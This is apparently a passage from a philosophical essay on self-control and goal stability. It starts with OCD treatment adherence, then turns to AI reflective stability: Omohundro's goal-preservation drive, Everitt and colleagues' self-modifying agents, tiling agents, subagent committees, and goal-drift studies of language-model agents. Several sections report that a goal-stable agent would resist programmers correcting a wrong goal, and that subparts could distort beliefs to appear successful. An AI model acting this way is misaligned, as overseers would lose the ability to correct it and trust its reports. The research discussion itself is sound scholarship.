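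If patients who were more motivated at the start were more likely to finish, that would support Edwards's picture, but the reviews do not establish this. Leeuwerik and colleagues recorded patients' age, education, symptoms and previous treatment, among other things, but not their initial motivation. *Predictors of response to cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT)*, another systematic review, found that patients' results may depend on how severe their symptoms are, how much they avoid what they fear, and whether they have had CBT before. However, the meta-analysis of 16 trials found that severity made no significant difference.

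What patients do during treatment appears to matter more. Leeuwerik and colleagues found that patients who did more of the tasks set between sessions improved more, with a medium to large association. Doing the tasks probably helps, but patients who are already improving may also find them easier to do. *Predictors of response* adds that a poor working relationship with the therapist may be linked to poor results. If so, some of what looks like the patient's own perseverance depends on the therapist.

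Other findings also suggest that company helps. Group treatment was the only characteristic that Leeuwerik and colleagues could connect with dropout, and fewer patients dropped out of it. *Unguided Computer-Assisted Self-Help Interventions Without Human Contact in Patients With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* reports that people working alone with a computer programme were about twice as likely to drop out as people on a waiting list or receiving a placebo. This evidence is of very low quality, and staying on a waiting list is easier than staying in any treatment. A better test would compare the same programme with and without a therapist.

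A first failure need not be final either. *CBT and pharmacotherapy after nonresponse for anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorders in youth* pooled studies of young people with OCD who had not improved with an earlier treatment. Only 6 per cent of those who went on to CBT dropped out, though parents presumably took many of them to their sessions.

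## Can an agent keep its goals stable by reflecting on them?

Patient B would be glad to lose his compulsions, but other people want to keep the desires they have. The regress objection applies to them too, because whatever protects a person's goals needs a motive of its own. An agent's goals are reflectively stable if the agent would choose to keep them when able to examine and change them. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have done much of the work on this property, since a machine might one day be able to rewrite its own program.

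### Gandhi refuses a pill

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses Gandhi as an example. In the version in LessWrong's *Preference stability*, someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. Gandhi knows this and expects that he would murder people if he took it. He thinks this would be bad, so he refuses. The present Gandhi has to make the decision, even though the later Gandhi might be content with his new desires.

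The same reasoning applies to a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine that always takes the action it expects will produce the most paperclips. If it stopped wanting paperclips, it would make fewer of them, so it will not choose to stop wanting them.

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all systems able to improve themselves will protect their utility functions, which assign each outcome a number for how desirable it is. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his talk about the paper, he imagined an agent that loves books until a mutation or a malicious suggestion gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then work against everything it used to want, so it has good reason to prevent the change.

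An agent that judges changes to its goals by its present goals will usually reject them, but Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent might have the odd goal of having a different goal. It might delete a part of its utility function that takes up a lot of storage and that it never expects to use. Or it might give itself a desire for revenge and show this desire to its enemies to deter them from attacking, an exception Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman. For example, a pacifist ruler could take a pill that made him vengeful if he thought it would prevent an invasion.

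The argument works equally well for bad goals. A contented murderer would refuse a pill that would turn him into Gandhi, for the same reason Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill. Frankfurt's willing addict, who would try to revive his craving if it faded, also wants to stay as he is. Reflective stability therefore does little to answer the authority regress, because an agent with almost any goal would endorse keeping it.

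### Which agents leave their goals alone

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when Omohundro's prediction holds. In their model, an agent repeatedly acts and observes the result, and each action can also replace the utility function the agent will use from then on. Their example is a chess program whose utility function rewards it for winning. The program discovers a bug that lets it replace this function with one that gives the maximum score whatever happens.

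Suppose the program plays one game after another, scores 1 for a win and wins 60 per cent of the time. Each game counts nine tenths as much as the one before, so a score of 1 in every game would be worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10, and its present play is worth 6. If it rewrites its utility function, it will have no reason to play well and will win only 10 per cent of its games. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent that evaluate this change differently.

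| Agent | How it evaluates its future | Value of keeping the goal | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, assuming that it will go on playing as it does now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, taking into account how it would really play | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change, because it will then be as satisfied as possible with every game, including the ones it loses. The realistic agent refuses to make it. The ignorant agent is indifferent and might make the change by accident. It resembles Frankfurt's wanton, who doesn't care which desire moves him, but it is indifferent only because it doesn't see what the change would do.

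Everitt and colleagues prove versions of all three results. They admit it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by their original goals, since such agents maximize exactly that. They also prove that a realistic agent never turns itself into something that will choose worse by those goals. An earlier proof in Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) covered an agent that modifies itself only for a definite gain. The newer proof also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

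So Gandhi refuses the pill only if he foresees what he would do after taking it and judges those actions by his present values. A hedonist would take it if he expected to enjoy the murders enough.

The proof assumes that the agent knows what each change would do to it. LessWrong points out that a less capable agent may want to preserve its goals without knowing which changes would do so. Other people may also not want an agent's goals to be stable. If programmers give a realistic agent the wrong goal, it will resist their attempts to correct the goal. If they meant its goal to develop as it learned more, it may turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. The model also covers only changes that an agent makes to itself, but people's goals often change without their choosing.

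### Parfit's nobleman

Parfit's young Russian, whom Korsgaard accused of being at war with himself, expects a change of this sort, so he signs a document giving his future estates to the peasants. He cannot revoke it without his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse. He tells her that if he loses his socialist ideals, she should think of the man who asks for her consent as "his corrupted later self". In middle age he does ask, and she refuses.

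The young man's ideals are reflectively stable, since he would choose to keep them and would turn down a pill that made him conservative. However, growing older will have the same effect as the pill, whether he agrees to it or not. The document ensures that the peasants will get the land even if he loses his ideals, but it does nothing to preserve those ideals. It relies on the law and his wife for its power, as Ulysses relied on his crew.

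Parfit used the case to illustrate his view that a person's earlier and later selves can be so weakly connected that they are almost like different people. The wife made her promise to the young socialist, who no longer exists in the relevant sense, so nobody can release her from it. Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that this view also implies that one self cannot make promises on behalf of another, yet the young man is trying to give away what his older self will inherit. The wife has also aged about twenty years. If that is long enough to replace her husband, it may have replaced her too, in which case the promise does not bind her. Beck adds that her marriage vows would have lapsed, making her the nobleman's widow.

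These objections are effective against the claim that the wife must keep her word. They threaten the plan less, since she might refuse just because she thinks the peasants should have the land. But then the plan depends on her keeping her own ideals for twenty years, and the nobleman has done nothing to secure them. He could appoint someone to watch over her, but that person's ideals might fade too. Adding guardians makes failure less likely if their ideals change independently, but there will always be a last guardian whom no one watches.

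### The pill in small doses

The nobleman can make his arrangements while his ideals are intact, but Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) describes a Gandhi whose judgment changes along with his goals. This time each pill makes him only 1 per cent less reluctant to murder, and he gets $1 million for taking it. He could give the money to charity, and a Gandhi with 99 per cent of his original reluctance is still very unlikely to hurt anyone. So he takes the pill, and then he gets the same offer again.

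Suppose that Gandhi would accept a loss of five points in all. After five pills, he is at 95 when he decides about the sixth. He now cares a little less about pacifism, and he would accept a loss of five more points. At 90, he would accept a fall to 85. At each stage he is comfortable with what he expects to become, but he ends up a murderer, which the original Gandhi would have done almost anything to avoid.

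A realistic agent would see this coming, and in principle that could be enough to stop it. Suppose that every Gandhi can predict what the later ones will do, and would rather take no pill than end up more than five points lower. A Gandhi at 5 or below will go to 0, because he doesn't mind losing that much. A Gandhi at 6 refuses, because one more pill would lead to 0, which is six points down. A Gandhi at 7 can safely take one pill, because he will stop at 6. By the same reasoning, there is a stopping point at every multiple of 6. The original Gandhi, at 100, takes four pills and stops at 96, because a fifth would lead him down to 90.

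This is a poor basis for pacifism, however, because the stopping points depend on what would happen more than ninety pills later. If the slide ended at 2 instead of 0, Gandhi would stop at 98. If he expected his later selves to be shortsighted, he would have to refuse the first pill and give up the money.

Alexander suggests that Gandhi should instead set a limit in advance, for example by swearing an oath to take only five pills. If he doesn't trust himself to keep it, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. Gandhi at 95 will want to replace the oath with one that lets him go down to 90. The old limit holds only if he still respects oaths, or if he still cares about his possessions and the friend is reliable. As with the nobleman, a weakening goal needs support from something that isn't weakening with it.

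Alexander thinks time can act like the pill. He describes playing a computer game at midnight. He always prefers ten more minutes to going to bed, so he plays until sunrise. His remedy is to treat midnight as the only limit he is likely to keep, so that his choice is between stopping then and playing all night. This is what Ainslie calls a personal rule, like Ruth's rule about cigarettes.

### Trusting a successor that reasons as you do

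Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found a related problem in formal logic in 2013. They studied what they called tiling agents, which build successors that share their important properties, as identical tiles repeat across a floor. Such an agent has to decide whether it can trust the successor. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that in a purely logical setting, trust means being able to prove that whatever the successor concludes will be true. The difficulty arises as follows:

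1. Machine A does something only if it can prove that the action is safe. It constructs its proofs in a formal system, T, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules.
2. A considers building machine B, which will follow the same policy and also use T. B will face situations that A cannot foresee, so A cannot check B's actions one by one.
3. A does know that B will take only actions that T proves to be safe. To approve of B, A therefore has to prove, within T, that whatever T proves to be safe really is safe.
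4. According to a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, T can prove "if T proves this statement, then it is true" only when T can already prove the statement itself.
5. So if A could prove what it needs for every possible action, T would also prove that every possible action is safe, including the dangerous ones.

The false statement that 0 equals 1 shows why Löb's theorem is plausible. A proof in T of "if T proves that 0 equals 1, then 0 equals 1" would amount to a proof that T never proves this falsehood, and so that T is consistent. Kurt Gödel had already shown that a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

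A cannot certify the standard it shares with B, but this does not suggest that B is unreliable, since B reasons exactly as A does. A could certify B if B used a weaker system, but B's successor would then need a still weaker one, and each generation could prove less. Or A could adopt a stronger system in which T can be certified, but the stronger system would itself be uncertified. This closely resembles the authority regress, with proof in place of endorsement.

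People seldom demand a proof before they trust themselves, and perhaps machines don't need one either. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem does not prevent trust between agents that reason with probabilities. They define trust so that an agent at one time trusts itself at another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that other self.

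Their results concern updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to do what it would have wanted to commit itself to before it knew what situation it was in. Suppose that someone who can predict you perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $10. If it lands tails, he gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying seems only to lose you $10. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $45 on average, so an updateless agent pays. Such an agent seems not to need oaths or friends to bind it, since it already acts as if it had bound itself.

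Demski and colleagues first prove that an updateless agent that chooses its entire plan at once never has a definite reason to modify itself, as long as its success depends only on its outward behaviour. They find this unsatisfying because an agent that makes a single decision has no later decisions to trust. A more realistic agent decides one step at a time. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. Two greens would earn the most, but if the agent thinks it is more than two-thirds likely to choose red on the other press, it expects more from pressing red now.

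To prove that the step-by-step agent will not change itself, Demski and colleagues have to assume that it never falls into traps of this kind. They call this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" and describe their results as mathematical sketches. The agent is in much the same position as Ruth, who has good reason to refuse a cigarette if she expects to refuse the later ones. The theory cannot give her that expectation if she has no other grounds for it.

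### Does stability need a single ruler?

So far, each agent has used one set of goals to judge every proposed change, which gives those goals a role rather like a ruler's. Omohundro thinks that agents come under pressure to be organised this way. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste time and money driving in circles. Philosophers call this a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes how someone with such preferences can make a series of trades and end up with what she started with, but poorer. An agent that ranks all its options with a single utility function is safe from this.

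John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) argues that a committee can also be safe from exploitation. Suppose two people share a pizza, and each can veto any exchange. One cares only about having pepperoni and the other only about having mushrooms, so they will refuse to swap either topping for the other. No single utility function describes the pair's preferences, because they keep whichever topping they have without being indifferent between the two. Yet nobody can lead them through a cycle of trades that leaves them worse off. Wentworth suggests that human behaviour may be more like that of such a committee than that of a single maximizer, which would give some support to subagent models of the mind.

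This argument depends mostly on the unanimity rule, as a commenter on *Why Subagents?* pointed out and Wentworth agreed. Wentworth added that the parts of a person may have vetoes over the things they care about directly. Ruth's interest in her health doesn't seem to have a veto, since she would have stopped smoking years ago if it did.

In 2023 Wentworth went further and withdrew his main claim. *Why Not Subagents?*, which he wrote with David Lorell, credits Nate Soares with persuading him that a committee of this kind misses opportunities. In their example, Wentworth and Lorell choose pizza toppings together and value the toppings as follows.

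| Topping | Value to David | Value to John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John will veto trading mushroom for anchovy, and David will veto trading anchovy for pepperoni. They could agree to give up these two vetoes before anyone offers them a trade. John would lose 1 whenever they traded mushroom for anchovy and gain 2 whenever they traded anchovy for pepperoni. David would gain 2 from the first trade and lose 1 from the second. If the two trades are equally likely, each of them expects to gain. If not, they can use a lottery to decide which vetoes to give up, with the odds set so that both still expect to gain. After agreeing, they rank the toppings as a single agent would, with pepperoni first and mushroom last.

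If this is right, a committee with vetoes may be hard to exploit, but it is not reflectively stable, because it would choose to become something more unified. The post lists several gaps in the argument. For example, if the members disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no lottery that suits them both. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* sets out a more basic disagreement. One speaker expects real systems to avoid sure losses but not always to take sure gains. The other expects sufficiently competent systems to do both.

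John also has a reason to break the agreement. When someone offers anchovy in exchange for mushroom, he would do better to use his veto, and an agreement he can ignore is worth nothing to David. Either something has to hold John to his word, or he has to care about losing David's cooperation later. The first looks like a ruler, and the second is Ainslie's answer to the same problem within one person. So Wentworth and Lorell show why divided agents might want to unite, but they assume that the agents have the power to do so.

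Even an agent with a single official goal may contain parts that pursue something else. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss this in *Embedded Agency*, an essay about agents that are part of the world they act on and are made of smaller parts. Suppose one part of an agent tries to form accurate beliefs, while another uses those beliefs to measure how well it is achieving the agent's goals. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, it may find it easier to distort the beliefs than to achieve the goals, and the agent would then wrongly think it was succeeding. A part with its own aims can also arise by accident. An agent searching for a procedure that performs well on some task may find one that pursues a goal of its own, and that goal may agree with the agent's only in the situations where the agent tested the procedure.

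This weakens the standard argument for stability. Gandhi can refuse a pill that someone offers him because he knows what it does. If part of his own mind controls what he believes about the pill, he may take it believing it is a vitamin. Reflecting on his goals will not help him, because the error is in his belief about the pill.

### Goal drift in language models

Researchers have recently begun to measure whether existing AI systems keep to their goals. They study agents built from language models, programs that produce text and can use it to carry out tasks. They use the term "goal drift" when an agent's behaviour departs over time from the goal in its initial instructions.

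In the *Technical Report* (2025) on goal drift by Rauno Arike and colleagues, agents drifted more if they had spent a while pursuing an instrumental goal, one that serves a further goal. Stating the main goal forcefully nearly eliminated drift in one of the other settings, but it was not enough in this one. To test whether the cause was the amount of text separating the agents from their instructions, the researchers replaced the instrumental phase with a single message that repeated one token, a short unit of text. The agents drifted less. When the researchers kept the users' messages but replaced the agents' earlier replies with repeated random sentences, the agents drifted more. The researchers concluded that drift comes mainly from pattern-matching, in which a model continues the patterns in the text before it.

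*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested more recent models as managers of a fictional hedge fund, with the goal of maximizing its profits. These agents kept to the goal well, even under pressure to abandon it. But when the researchers started them with the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often continued its behavior instead of returning to the goal.

This is good evidence that a long record can make an agent less likely to follow its instructions, but much weaker evidence about self-government, which depends on how an agent's behaviour relates to its own goals. The researchers supplied the goal of making a profit. If Ruth's employer tells her to maximize profits and she gradually stops doing so, she may be careless, or she may have come to think that the fund's customers deserve better. Neither would show that she had lost control of herself. A language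 model may have no goal of its own beyond what the preceding text suggests. In that case, neither the drifting agent nor the steady one had endorsed a goal that it could then abandon or defend against temptation.

For the same reason, steady behaviour does not prove self-government. A hypnotist could give Ruth a lifelong aversion to tobacco. *Inherited Goal Drift* also warns that agents that resist drift may resist correction.

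To find a failure of self-government, researchers would need an agent that endorses a goal, notices that it is departing from that goal, and does so anyway, as the unwilling addict does when he takes the drug. They could tell the agent what pressure it will face, ask whether it would accept the resulting change, and compare its answer with what it later did. But if the model mostly continues whatever text it is given, its answer might depend on the wording of the question as much as its trades depended on the record.
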